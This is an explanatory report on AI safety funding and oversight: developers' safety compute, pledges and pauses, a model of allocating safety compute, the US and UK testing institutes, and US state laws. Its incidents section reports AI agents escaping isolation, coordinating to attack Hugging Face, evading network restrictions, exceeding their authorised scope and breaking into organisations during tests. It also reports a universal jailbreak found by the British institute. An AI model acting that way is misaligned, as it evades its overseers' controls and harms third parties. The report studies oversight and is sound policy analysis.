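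Donors spend less than AI companies. In a forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) put worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. The post cites no source for this figure, and it is unclear whether the figure includes the developers' own work. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced in early 2025 that it expected to give about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. Governments also provide some grants.

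| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's operating expenses, 2025 | $12.65 billion | Company accounts |
| Anthropic's compute, 2025 | $7.33 billion | Company accounts |
| Anthropic's compute, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Company accounts |
| Anthropic's safety compute, first half of 2026 | About $0.39 billion | Calculation from a self-reported share |
| AI safety worldwide, 2024 | Just over $0.1 billion | Forum post with no source |
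| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals | About $0.04 billion | Funder's announced plan |

A shortage of cash doesn't explain Anthropic's 6%. The company had raised $141 billion by June 2026 and still had about $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the commentator thezvi. Compute is scarcer. Anthropic says that its demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply, and it has to book most of its capacity years ahead. So a safety team that needs more compute at short notice usually has to take it from another team at the company.

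### Promises of compute and promises to stop

OpenAI made the best-known advance commitment of compute to safety research. In July 2023 it pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. The pledge didn't cover compute acquired later, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company added capacity. If capacity doubled every year, the 2023 stock would be a sixteenth of the total by 2027, and the pledged fifth of that stock would be 1.25% of the total.

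The team doesn't seem to have received even that. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%.

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of the research compute in the calculation above would be about $2.2 billion for the half-year, more than five times what Anthropic seems to have spent. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because its 6% may leave out some work that counts as ethical use.

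Anthropic's main promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy, was to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment and rewrote the policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It still supports pausing in principle. The Decoder reported later in 2026 that Anthropic wanted the world to have a verifiable option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development.

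Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, agreeing to internal controls and independent audits. But as Gan points out, the accord sets aside no compute for safety research, so it didn't revive the idea of a fixed share.

### What the summer of 2026 changed

By then the companies had paid for some delays that they had not promised. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

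Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said one security incident was the first he had "felt very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

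OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, according to The Signal, a newsletter. It then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Anthropic also paused some riskier training for several weeks and moved staff to security. In its October filing, it disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

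OpenAI had to stop again within a month, after an agent in a training run got around the network restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The company then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

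The cost of these pauses is hard to estimate. Anthropic's compute cost about $340 million a week in the first half of 2026, so a complete two-week halt to everything except paid service would tie up about $500 million of capacity. This is an illustrative upper-end figure, because the actual pauses covered only some of the work and a company can lend idle chips to customers or safety researchers. The larger cost is probably from releasing a model later. OpenAI gave up whatever GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned from October, an amount it cannot observe.

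It is also unclear whether the extra effort lasted. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August and six days later began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model. Anthropic's only published measurement of safety compute covers a week that ended three days before the company halted its hacking tests, so it can't show whether the incidents raised the share of compute used for safety. Anthropic has said it will publish such figures regularly, and a second one would help a lot in answering that question.

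On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. He wanted developers to use the extra time for safety research. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax". Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that companies would pace AI safely on their own.

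Anthropic committed to the first step, the evaluators, whatever others did. It didn't slow its releases, and Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the essay. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding doesn't prove that safety work suffered, because a company can speed up and still spend more on safety. Outsiders can't check the finding closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

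### The safety tax

The "safety tax" is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. It isn't a literal tax, and a developer that avoids these sacrifices can gain on one that makes them.

Suppose two rival labs each have a new model ready, and two more months of testing would save a lab $2 billion by preventing accidents. If both labs wait, each loses $1 billion in postponed sales. If only one waits, it loses $3 billion, because it also loses $2 billion of business to its rival.

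| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lab waits | +$1 billion | −$1 billion |
| Lab releases | +$2 billion | $0 |

Each lab does better by releasing regardless of what the other does, so both release and get nothing, although both would have gained $1 billion by waiting. A promise to wait doesn't help unless each lab can check that the other is keeping it. This is the best argument for Anthropic's position that a pause has to be verifiable. thezvi reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own, and thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

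The example assumes customers don't care which model is safer, which may be wrong. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic told investors that reliable, trustworthy and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it", as quoted in Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. If waiting won a lab $4 billion in extra business from cautious customers, it would wait even if its rival released its model.

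Anthropic's growth is at least consistent with this and suggests that a reputation for safety hasn't driven customers away. But its models are capable as well as careful, so its revenue doesn't measure how much customers pay for safety, and the same prospectus called the returns on safety investment unclear. Customers also have the most reason to pay for protection they get themselves, such as a model that doesn't delete their files, and less reason to pay to protect others, such as Hugging Face, the victim of a test that no customer had ordered.

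The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* describes a paradox in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company argues that AI must become more powerful to become safer. On that view, almost any research could count as safety spending, which makes the spending harder to measure. Anthropic counts work evenly split between safety and capability as capability work. This guards against overcounting safety spending in its own figures but leaves out some work that does make models safer.

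### Taking compute from customers or from research

If rivalry keeps the safety share low, a government could set a minimum. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed requiring developers to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. It also proposed a monthly ceiling on risk and limits on the models developers use for research.

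Gan asks who should give up the compute. He models one lab that, at full speed, puts 50% of its compute into capability research (making models more powerful), 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The lab's total compute doubles every six months, and it goes from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts in 18 months. Gan puts the chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way at 75%, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

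Capability advances with the square root of the compute spent on it, and faster as the models doing the research improve. Halving the research share therefore cuts the pace to 71% of what it was, and because the lab's compute keeps growing, it delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months. Safety knowledge, S, grows each month by

σ × [½ + ½√(s/s₀)]

where s is the safety share, s₀ is the original 5%, and σ sets how productive the work is. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab learns something just by studying models in use. Doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.

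The danger in any month is

λ = [h + k × speed] × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly risk from having a model of a given ability around, and k is the risk from each step up in ability. Both rise as models become more capable. Slower research doesn't directly reduce either one, and it exposes people to h for longer, but it gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. Adding up λ over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is about 1.39, which gives the 75%.

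Gan then lets a regulator take away 11.5% of the value customers would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. Because that value also grows with the square root of the customers' share, their share can fall from 45% to 35.2%. This gives safety 14.8% and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 57.7%.

Spending the same allowance early reduces the probability of catastrophe more. If safety gets about 26% of compute until the lab is 30% of the way to its final capability, and 5% after that, the probability falls to 52.1%. A twelve-stage schedule that starts with more than a third of compute in safety lowers it to 51%. Early knowledge protects against all the danger still to come, and customers lose less at the start, when the lab has less compute and weaker models. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it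 to 14%.

These percentages are outputs of a scenario, not estimates of what safety compute would achieve. Gan chose σ so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is his reading of another judgement by the AI Futures Project. He therefore assumes that safety research is productive, and also that the danger ends once the lab reaches its final capability. In a variant where the danger continues, giving safety a steady 14.5% of compute lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 99.98% to 99.25%.

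### The funding threshold

Starting from the 14.8% allocation, each further unit of compute moved into safety reduces the danger by 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because taking it from research also slows the frontier. But the slowdown also hurts customers, who get better models later and wait longer for the lab to finish its capability research and hand over the compute.

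How much that second delay matters depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use. Gan finds a break-even point, the "funding threshold," at a customer share of 63.5% after the research ends. Extra safety compute is cheaper to take from customers above that share and from capability research below it.

| Customers' share after research ends | Danger removed per unit of service lost, if customers give up compute | The same, if research gives it up |
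|---|---|---|
| 95% (they can use all the freed compute) | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% (they can use none of it) | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The answer is sensitive to how much of its compute a lab already puts into capability research. Above about 64%, cutting that research delays progress so little that it is the better source of extra safety compute in both rows. Gan applies this to Anthropic, where at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute there should come from slowing capability work. He acknowledges that the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be under 64%. The corresponding figure for 2025 was 62%, just below that threshold.

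The result also depends on how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers, which Gan chose to model with a square root. If he uses a fourth root, so that the value falls off faster, the compute should come from research in both rows. If he raises compute to the power of three-quarters, it should come from customers. Short-run evidence on what buyers pay for AI services favours the fourth root or something steeper, though he warns that buyers may respond more over a longer period. Together with the Anthropic figures, this evidence favours taking compute from research, but it isn't strong enough to settle a rule for every developer.

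The model accounts for rivals only by limiting any delay to 12 months, and it assumes that a regulator can see how a lab uses its compute. An inspector might be able to tell training from customer service, but would find it much harder to tell safety research from capability research, especially when one experiment serves both. Anthropic says it plans its compute as one pool, "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". To enforce a safety share, a regulator would first have to make developers account for safety compute separately, which Anthropic, at least, doesn't yet do.

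## Public AI testing institutes in the United States and Britain

To tell safety research from capability research inside a developer's data centre, inspectors would need to know how people build frontier models. The American and British governments each have an office that employs people with that knowledge. Both offices began in 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute", and both need developers' consent to test unreleased models. The British office has about eight times as much public funding as the American one, although most leading developers are American.

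### The American centre

The Biden administration set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk reported that administration officials said dropping "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The bill that would establish it in law calls it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

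The centre has a new name, but two people familiar with it told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under President Biden. It is small, but many people in Washington rate its technical staff among the best in government. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models.

Its leadership has been much less steady. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because he had worked as a researcher at Anthropic, to which the administration was hostile. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.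 In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

The centre's findings don't seem to have much influence inside the government either. The centre had little effect on the Commerce Department's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, although it had apparently tested the technology only days before and Fall had received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people the president listens to, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders.

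### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A Conservative government founded it, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 kept it, changing "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. It can't compel a developer to hand over a model or repair a fault, but it supplies evidence to regulators that have legal powers. It has more than three times as many staff as the American centre and is better connected. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

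The institute's testers look for dangerous abilities and for ways around a model's safeguards. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But defeating the safeguards was getting harder. Experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later.

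According to Transformer, OpenAI's public safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that the American centre found. The American centre may have reported findings privately, but American users still benefit from testing that British taxpayers pay for.

Britain spends about $1.30 a person on its institute each year, while the American appropriation comes to 3 cents a person. The theory of public goods would predict the reverse. Olson argued that an actor with a large enough stake will still pay for a public good whatever the others do, and the United States, with most of the developers and a much bigger economy, looks like that actor. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that since the frontier labs are American, it would be good for the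 United States to be able to do what the British institute does.

### An overseer that pays for engineering

The British institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research that had about £27 million by February 2026. So an oversight body is paying for research that could lead to engineering safeguards developers anywhere can use.

*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects in the Canadian part of the initiative, supported by the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. Each receives $165,000 a year, presumably in Canadian dollars, for one year and possibly a second, along with computing resources and expert advice. The grants total $660,000 for the first year, or $1.32 million if all four projects run for two.

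One of the projects, led by Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, deals with failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million uses. A laboratory that runs 10,000 independent tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen, and would need roughly 3 million tests for a 95% chance. Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools that other fields use for rare events. A better method would help developers build safer models and help the institute's own testers detect rare failures.

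OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the project, about a fifth of its total funding, and the institute that leads the project also tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI could decline to give again, but it has less leverage than a developer has over an auditor it hires, because its money goes to outside researchers rather than to the testers.

### Six times or eight times

Press accounts disagree about how much larger the British budget is. In July 2026 Transformer wrote that the British institute had almost six times the American centre's funding. In November an Associated Press report carried by ABC News put the British budget at about eight times the American centre's.

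Most of the difference comes from the American figure. ABC News used the $10 million a year that Congress provides. Transformer counted $15 million because the centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' computer systems.

| Account | American funding | Ratio | Implied British funding |
|---|---|---|---|
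| Transformer, July 2026 | $15 million | Almost 6 | Almost $90 million |
| ABC News, November 2026 | $10 million | About 8 | About $80 million |

The British government has put the institute's budget at £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is 8.8 times what Congress appropriates for the American centre and 5.9 times what the centre can spend with the loan included. The larger ratio better measures each country's commitment, because the loan is temporary.

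The centre may also have to repay the loan from later budgets. The fund's managers began to prioritise full repayment in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). Full repayment would equal a year's appropriation for the centre.

Both institutes are small compared with the companies they test. Anthropic spends about $15 million a week on safety compute, according to the earlier estimate based on its own figures, which is as much as the American centre's budget for the year.

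### From an authorised sum to a budget

Several proposals in Congress would give the American centre more.

| Proposal | Amount per year | Fiscal years | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 2027–2032 | Approved by a House committee, June 2026 |
| Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | Not specified in reports | Withdrawn |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | 2027–2029 | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

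The $20 million comes from a House rule, not an estimate of what the centre needs. The rule prevents a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which Transformer reported was $20 million. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Representative Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and offered his amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre would need. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured more money but didn't want to "undermine future progress on the bill".

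A budget of $20 million would be a third more than the $15 million that the centre has available in 2026. The $100 million in the Great American AI Act would raise its budget far more, to slightly above that of its British counterpart. But that funding is part of a draft of nearly 270 pages, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, which would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. Most Democrats thought this provision too broad, and Transformer judged that it left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

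These bills would only authorise spending. The centre's money comes from the annual appropriations act for the Commerce and Justice departments and science agencies. In fiscal 2026 the statement accompanying that act set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work, including "up to" $10 million for the centre, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. NIST could therefore give the centre less than $10 million and still follow the instructions.

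The centre's money is also part of a larger NIST account for laboratory research, which may soon shrink. The account provided $843.9 million for laboratory programmes in fiscal 2026. For 2027 NIST requested $729.2 million, and the House version of the bill provides $725.4 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). NIST's request still included $17 million more for AI, partly to expand the centre.

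At the House figure, giving the centre $20 million would mean cutting the rest of the laboratory programmes by an average of about 15%, and giving it $100 million would mean cutting them by 25%. Those programmes include quantum computing, biotechnology, communications and the measurement services that industry relies on, so even legislators who want more AI testing may hesitate. Appropriators could avoid these cuts by enlarging the whole account, but they would have to find the money elsewhere in the bill.

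In fiscal 2026 Congress provided $405.3 million from the same NIST account for local projects its members had requested, about 40 times the centre's share. Members can tell voters which local college or laboratory received a grant. The centre's work isn't tied to any one district, and since June 2026 it has had no published results to show.

The Senate Appropriations Committee released its fiscal 2027 bill in November. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST as a way to make the country more competitive. A summary from the committee's Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, without giving a figure for the centre. The centre's 2027 funding is not settled because the two chambers still have to agree on a final bill.

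Congress hadn't passed any of its regular appropriations bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), and a temporary law is funding military construction until 11 December, largely at the previous year's level. Such laws usually treat other departments in much the same way. If this one does, the centre is still running on $10 million a year, and part of the first year covered by H.R. 9363 will have passed before any increase arrives.

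### Why the larger country pays less

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said recruitment was difficult because people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He wants them to join the government for limited "tours of duty". If each specialist cost $400,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing.

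High private salaries limit how many people the American institute can hire with $10 million, but they don't explain why Congress appropriates no more than that, since expensive talent is a reason to appropriate more. The British institute hires from the same market with almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. It may therefore have nearly twice as much to spend per employee, though some of its funding goes to grants and computing.

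The lack of a statute also does little to explain the size of the American centre's budget. Congress funds the centre without one, and the better-funded British institute has no statute either. A statute might help with hiring by making the centre more permanent, because specialists may be reluctant to leave a well-paid job for an office that could disappear after an election.

Distrust between administrations has damaged the American institute, most obviously through the removal of Burns, but it hasn't changed the budget, which has been the same under Biden and Trump. A change of government doesn't necessarily hurt such a body, since the British institute also went through a change of governing party and then dropped the word "safety" from its name.

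Support for a larger American budget is unusually broad. The House science committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million amendment. House members (2026) wrote to appropriators in April asking them to fund NIST's AI work in full. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that the centre has the right focus but needs more capacity.

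The more convincing explanation is that few people lose anything when the increase fails to happen. Many American legislators would like the centre to have more money, but supporting an increase doesn't require them to give up anything else, and it can be blocked at any of several steps in the budget process. British ministers decide a department's budget among themselves, and Parliament votes on the spending but almost never changes the amounts, so a prime minister who wants a testing institute can fund one quickly. These procedures don't explain why British ministers wanted one so much more than American presidents did. With only two countries to compare, it is also hard to separate the effect of the procedures from the effect of that greater interest.

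### Overseers with and without powers

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to ABC News. OpenAI has reasons to want this. Taxpayers fund the centre, which can't order a developer to delay a model or install a safeguard, and OpenAI gets expert testing and perhaps some public trust.

OpenAI's support shows little about whether developers would pay for an overseer that could overrule them, though the company may sincerely want better testing. The Great American AI Act would be a weak test of this. Under the draft, the centre would license private auditors and every large frontier developer would need one, but developers could ignore the auditors' recommendations.

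The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026 its AI Act has allowed the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and order changes. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $30 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $900 million, or ten times the British institute's yearly budget. The office has more than 125 staff, though some of them promote AI instead of policing it. When the Commission published a voluntary code in 2025 to help developers comply with the act, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused. So some developers will cooperate with an overseer that has real powers, though signing a code is a much smaller burden than obeying an order to withdraw a model.

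### Closer to the White House

ABC News, citing two anonymous former officials, says the White House recently asked officials at the American centre to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to President Trump would give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

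The second view has some merit. British officials have worked close to the prime minister without the institute's findings disappearing. Kratsios's position has also moved in the centre's favour. In January 2026 he told Congress that the centre should concentrate on standards, NIST's traditional strength, but by July he was asking for resources to test models. A centre with a patron in the White House might also be more likely to be heard the next time the government decides whether to restrict a model.

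But the president can't appropriate money. FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027* reports that his budget asked Congress to cut NIST by $993 million, and that appropriators had largely ignored his earlier attempts to cut the agency. They can also ignore a request to give it more. The executive branch has more control over loans like the one from the Technology Modernization Fund. The White House proposed letting agencies move up to $100 million a year of unused money into that fund, but neither chamber's bill includes this proposal. Both bills provide $5 million for the whole fund, half of what it has lent to the centre.

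The centre's independence was at risk before its reporting line changed. Months earlier, when the centre answered only to the Commerce Department, the administration had removed a director and stopped publication. Moving the centre back under NIST's full control therefore wouldn't be enough to protect it. A law could do more by requiring the centre to publish its results, except for details that would help an attacker, and by limiting the grounds for dismissing its director.

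Publishing its findings would probably also help the AI centre get funding. American car-safety regulators crash vehicles into walls and release the results, so the public can see what the testing is for. Members of Congress asked in August why the centre's reports had stopped. Until the reports resume, the committees choosing between $10 million, $20 million and $100 million in funding will have no new public findings to help them judge the value of its work.

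## American state laws: from a public board to paid auditors

The federal testing centre has no power over developers, but several states have tried to regulate them directly. In 2024 the California legislature voted to create a public board that would approve the rules for frontier models. By September 2026 it had settled for designating private auditors, whom developers don't have to hire. Opponents of these laws have often argued about cost, but seldom about the cost to the state.

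### The board that California almost created

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, and put reasonable safeguards in place before releasing it. Outside auditors would have checked their work. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, the bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

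The public overseer changed from draft to draft. An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* had a Frontier Model Division that could charge fees and keep them in its own fund, but couldn't spend the money until legislators appropriated it. A middle version, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, had both the division and a new Board of Frontier Models. A late text from the California Legislature had no division. Instead, an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, would write the regulations and the board would have to approve them.

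By then the board had become a check on rule-making, and private auditors would have done most of the inspecting. Only the state's lawyers could have compelled a developer to do anything, and they would have had to sue. A late amendment stopped the Attorney General from seeking civil penalties unless harm had occurred or was imminent.

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) listed opponents of SB 1047 who included academics from seven University of California campuses and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Two years later, Lofgren said she would have voted to give the federal centre $100 million a year. Her positions are compatible because the federal centre can't block a release, as SB 1047 could have.

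Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he objected that the bill "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone uses it in a high-risk setting. This objection is reasonable for a rule on hiring software, where the harm depends on the use, but weaker for a model that can help build a weapon, because customers who write emails with it and customers who misuse it have access to the same model.

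### Reports to the state in California and New York

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without creating a board. Large developers must publish a framework on how they manage catastrophic risks, and comply with it. The Governor of California (2025) announced that companies would report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, that the Attorney General could seek civil penalties, and that the Department of Technology would recommend updates to the law every year. Developers therefore do and fund most of the checking, and three existing public offices do the rest.

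The July 2025 draft would have required an independent audit of each large developer every year from 2030, but the final law does not require these audits. The legislature concedes in its findings (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

New York came closer to creating a standing oversight body. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Every three months, large developers must send the office a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed in models they use internally (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office can issue regulations and require more reports, but it doesn't test models itself.

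The department already recovers its operating costs from the banks and insurers it supervises. Funding the AI office the same way would charge a few very large companies instead of taxpayers. The office will be able to find these companies easily because each must file a statement of its addresses and owners with it.

The office has little power to punish developers. It can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file that statement or to correct false information in it. For more serious violations, the state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The original version of the law allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) on AI Law Wiki, an unofficial reference site. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 48 minutes in the first half of 2026, so bad publicity may worry such a company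 more than the fine.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrower than readers might expect. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. No one is known to have been injured when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so under New York's definition the attack would probably be reportable only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, or if the damage had reached $1 billion.

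### California's commission comes and goes

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, a requirement that California dropped. Under this kind of mandate, the audited company usually pays for the audit, and the state needs staff only to make sure it happens.

California spent 2025 and 2026 working out who the auditors should be. State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 went through several quite different designs, shown in the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

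| Version | Overseer | Fees for the state's work | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Private bodies chosen by the Attorney General | Paid by the private bodies | Certification helps them in court |
| January 2026 | State commission, which picks the private bodies | Paid by the private bodies | No legal presumption |
| June 2026 | State commission, which writes audit standards | None | No legal presumption |
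| Signed September 2026 | Existing agency, which designates auditors | None | Audits voluntary, but relevant in court |

Under the first version, a developer with a certified model would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care unless an injured person could overcome that presumption. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called the cost to the state's Department of Justice "unknown, potentially significant".

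By July 2026 the bill proposed a seven-member commission, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Two members would have come from AI businesses, and the others would have included an academic, a workers' representative and the Attorney General. The commission would have written one standard for complying with the law and a stricter one for safety beyond what the law required.

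The commission doesn't seem to have been dropped because of its budget. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills cost, let SB 813 through on 13 August and asked only for the removal of "contingency language" (*Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026*, 2026). The committee was willing to block AI legislation, since it stopped another of McNerney's bills, on AI in critical infrastructure, at the same hearing. Amendments removed the commission 11 days later. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the change but still opposed the bill. The Senate, which had passed the earlier version with the commission by 31 votes to 7, approved the final version by 37 to 0.

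The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. It appropriates no money and explicitly makes hiring one voluntary for developers. These auditors must report to the state each year on their methods and funding, but they don't have to disclose what they found in anyone's model.

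A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors more tightly. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry, due by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state AI law, and they must pay an annual fee. The agency can investigate an auditor, remove it from the registry and refer it to the Attorney General. Neither law lets the state order a developer to fix a model.

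When the governor signed both bills on 9 September, California still required no developer to have an audit. The Business Software Alliance had called it premature to designate auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed auditing. The objection was reasonable, although a register of qualified auditors would be useful if the legislature later made audits compulsory. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

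### What the state expected to spend

The published estimates for these laws mostly cover the budget of the overseer.

| Overseer | Estimated yearly cost | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department staff for SB 53, July 2025 draft | About $2 million | Taxpayers |
| Auditor registry for AB 1405, July 2025 draft | $5 million to $10 million | Taxpayers and auditors |
| Commission in a proposed ballot measure | Tens of millions | Developers |

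California's Department of Justice based its $2 million estimate on eight lawyers, analysts and other staff, plus outside consultants. It said it couldn't absorb the cost in its existing budget. The registry estimate is less precise. The Government Operations Agency said the figure depended on staffing, complaints, maintenance and how complex the website would be, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

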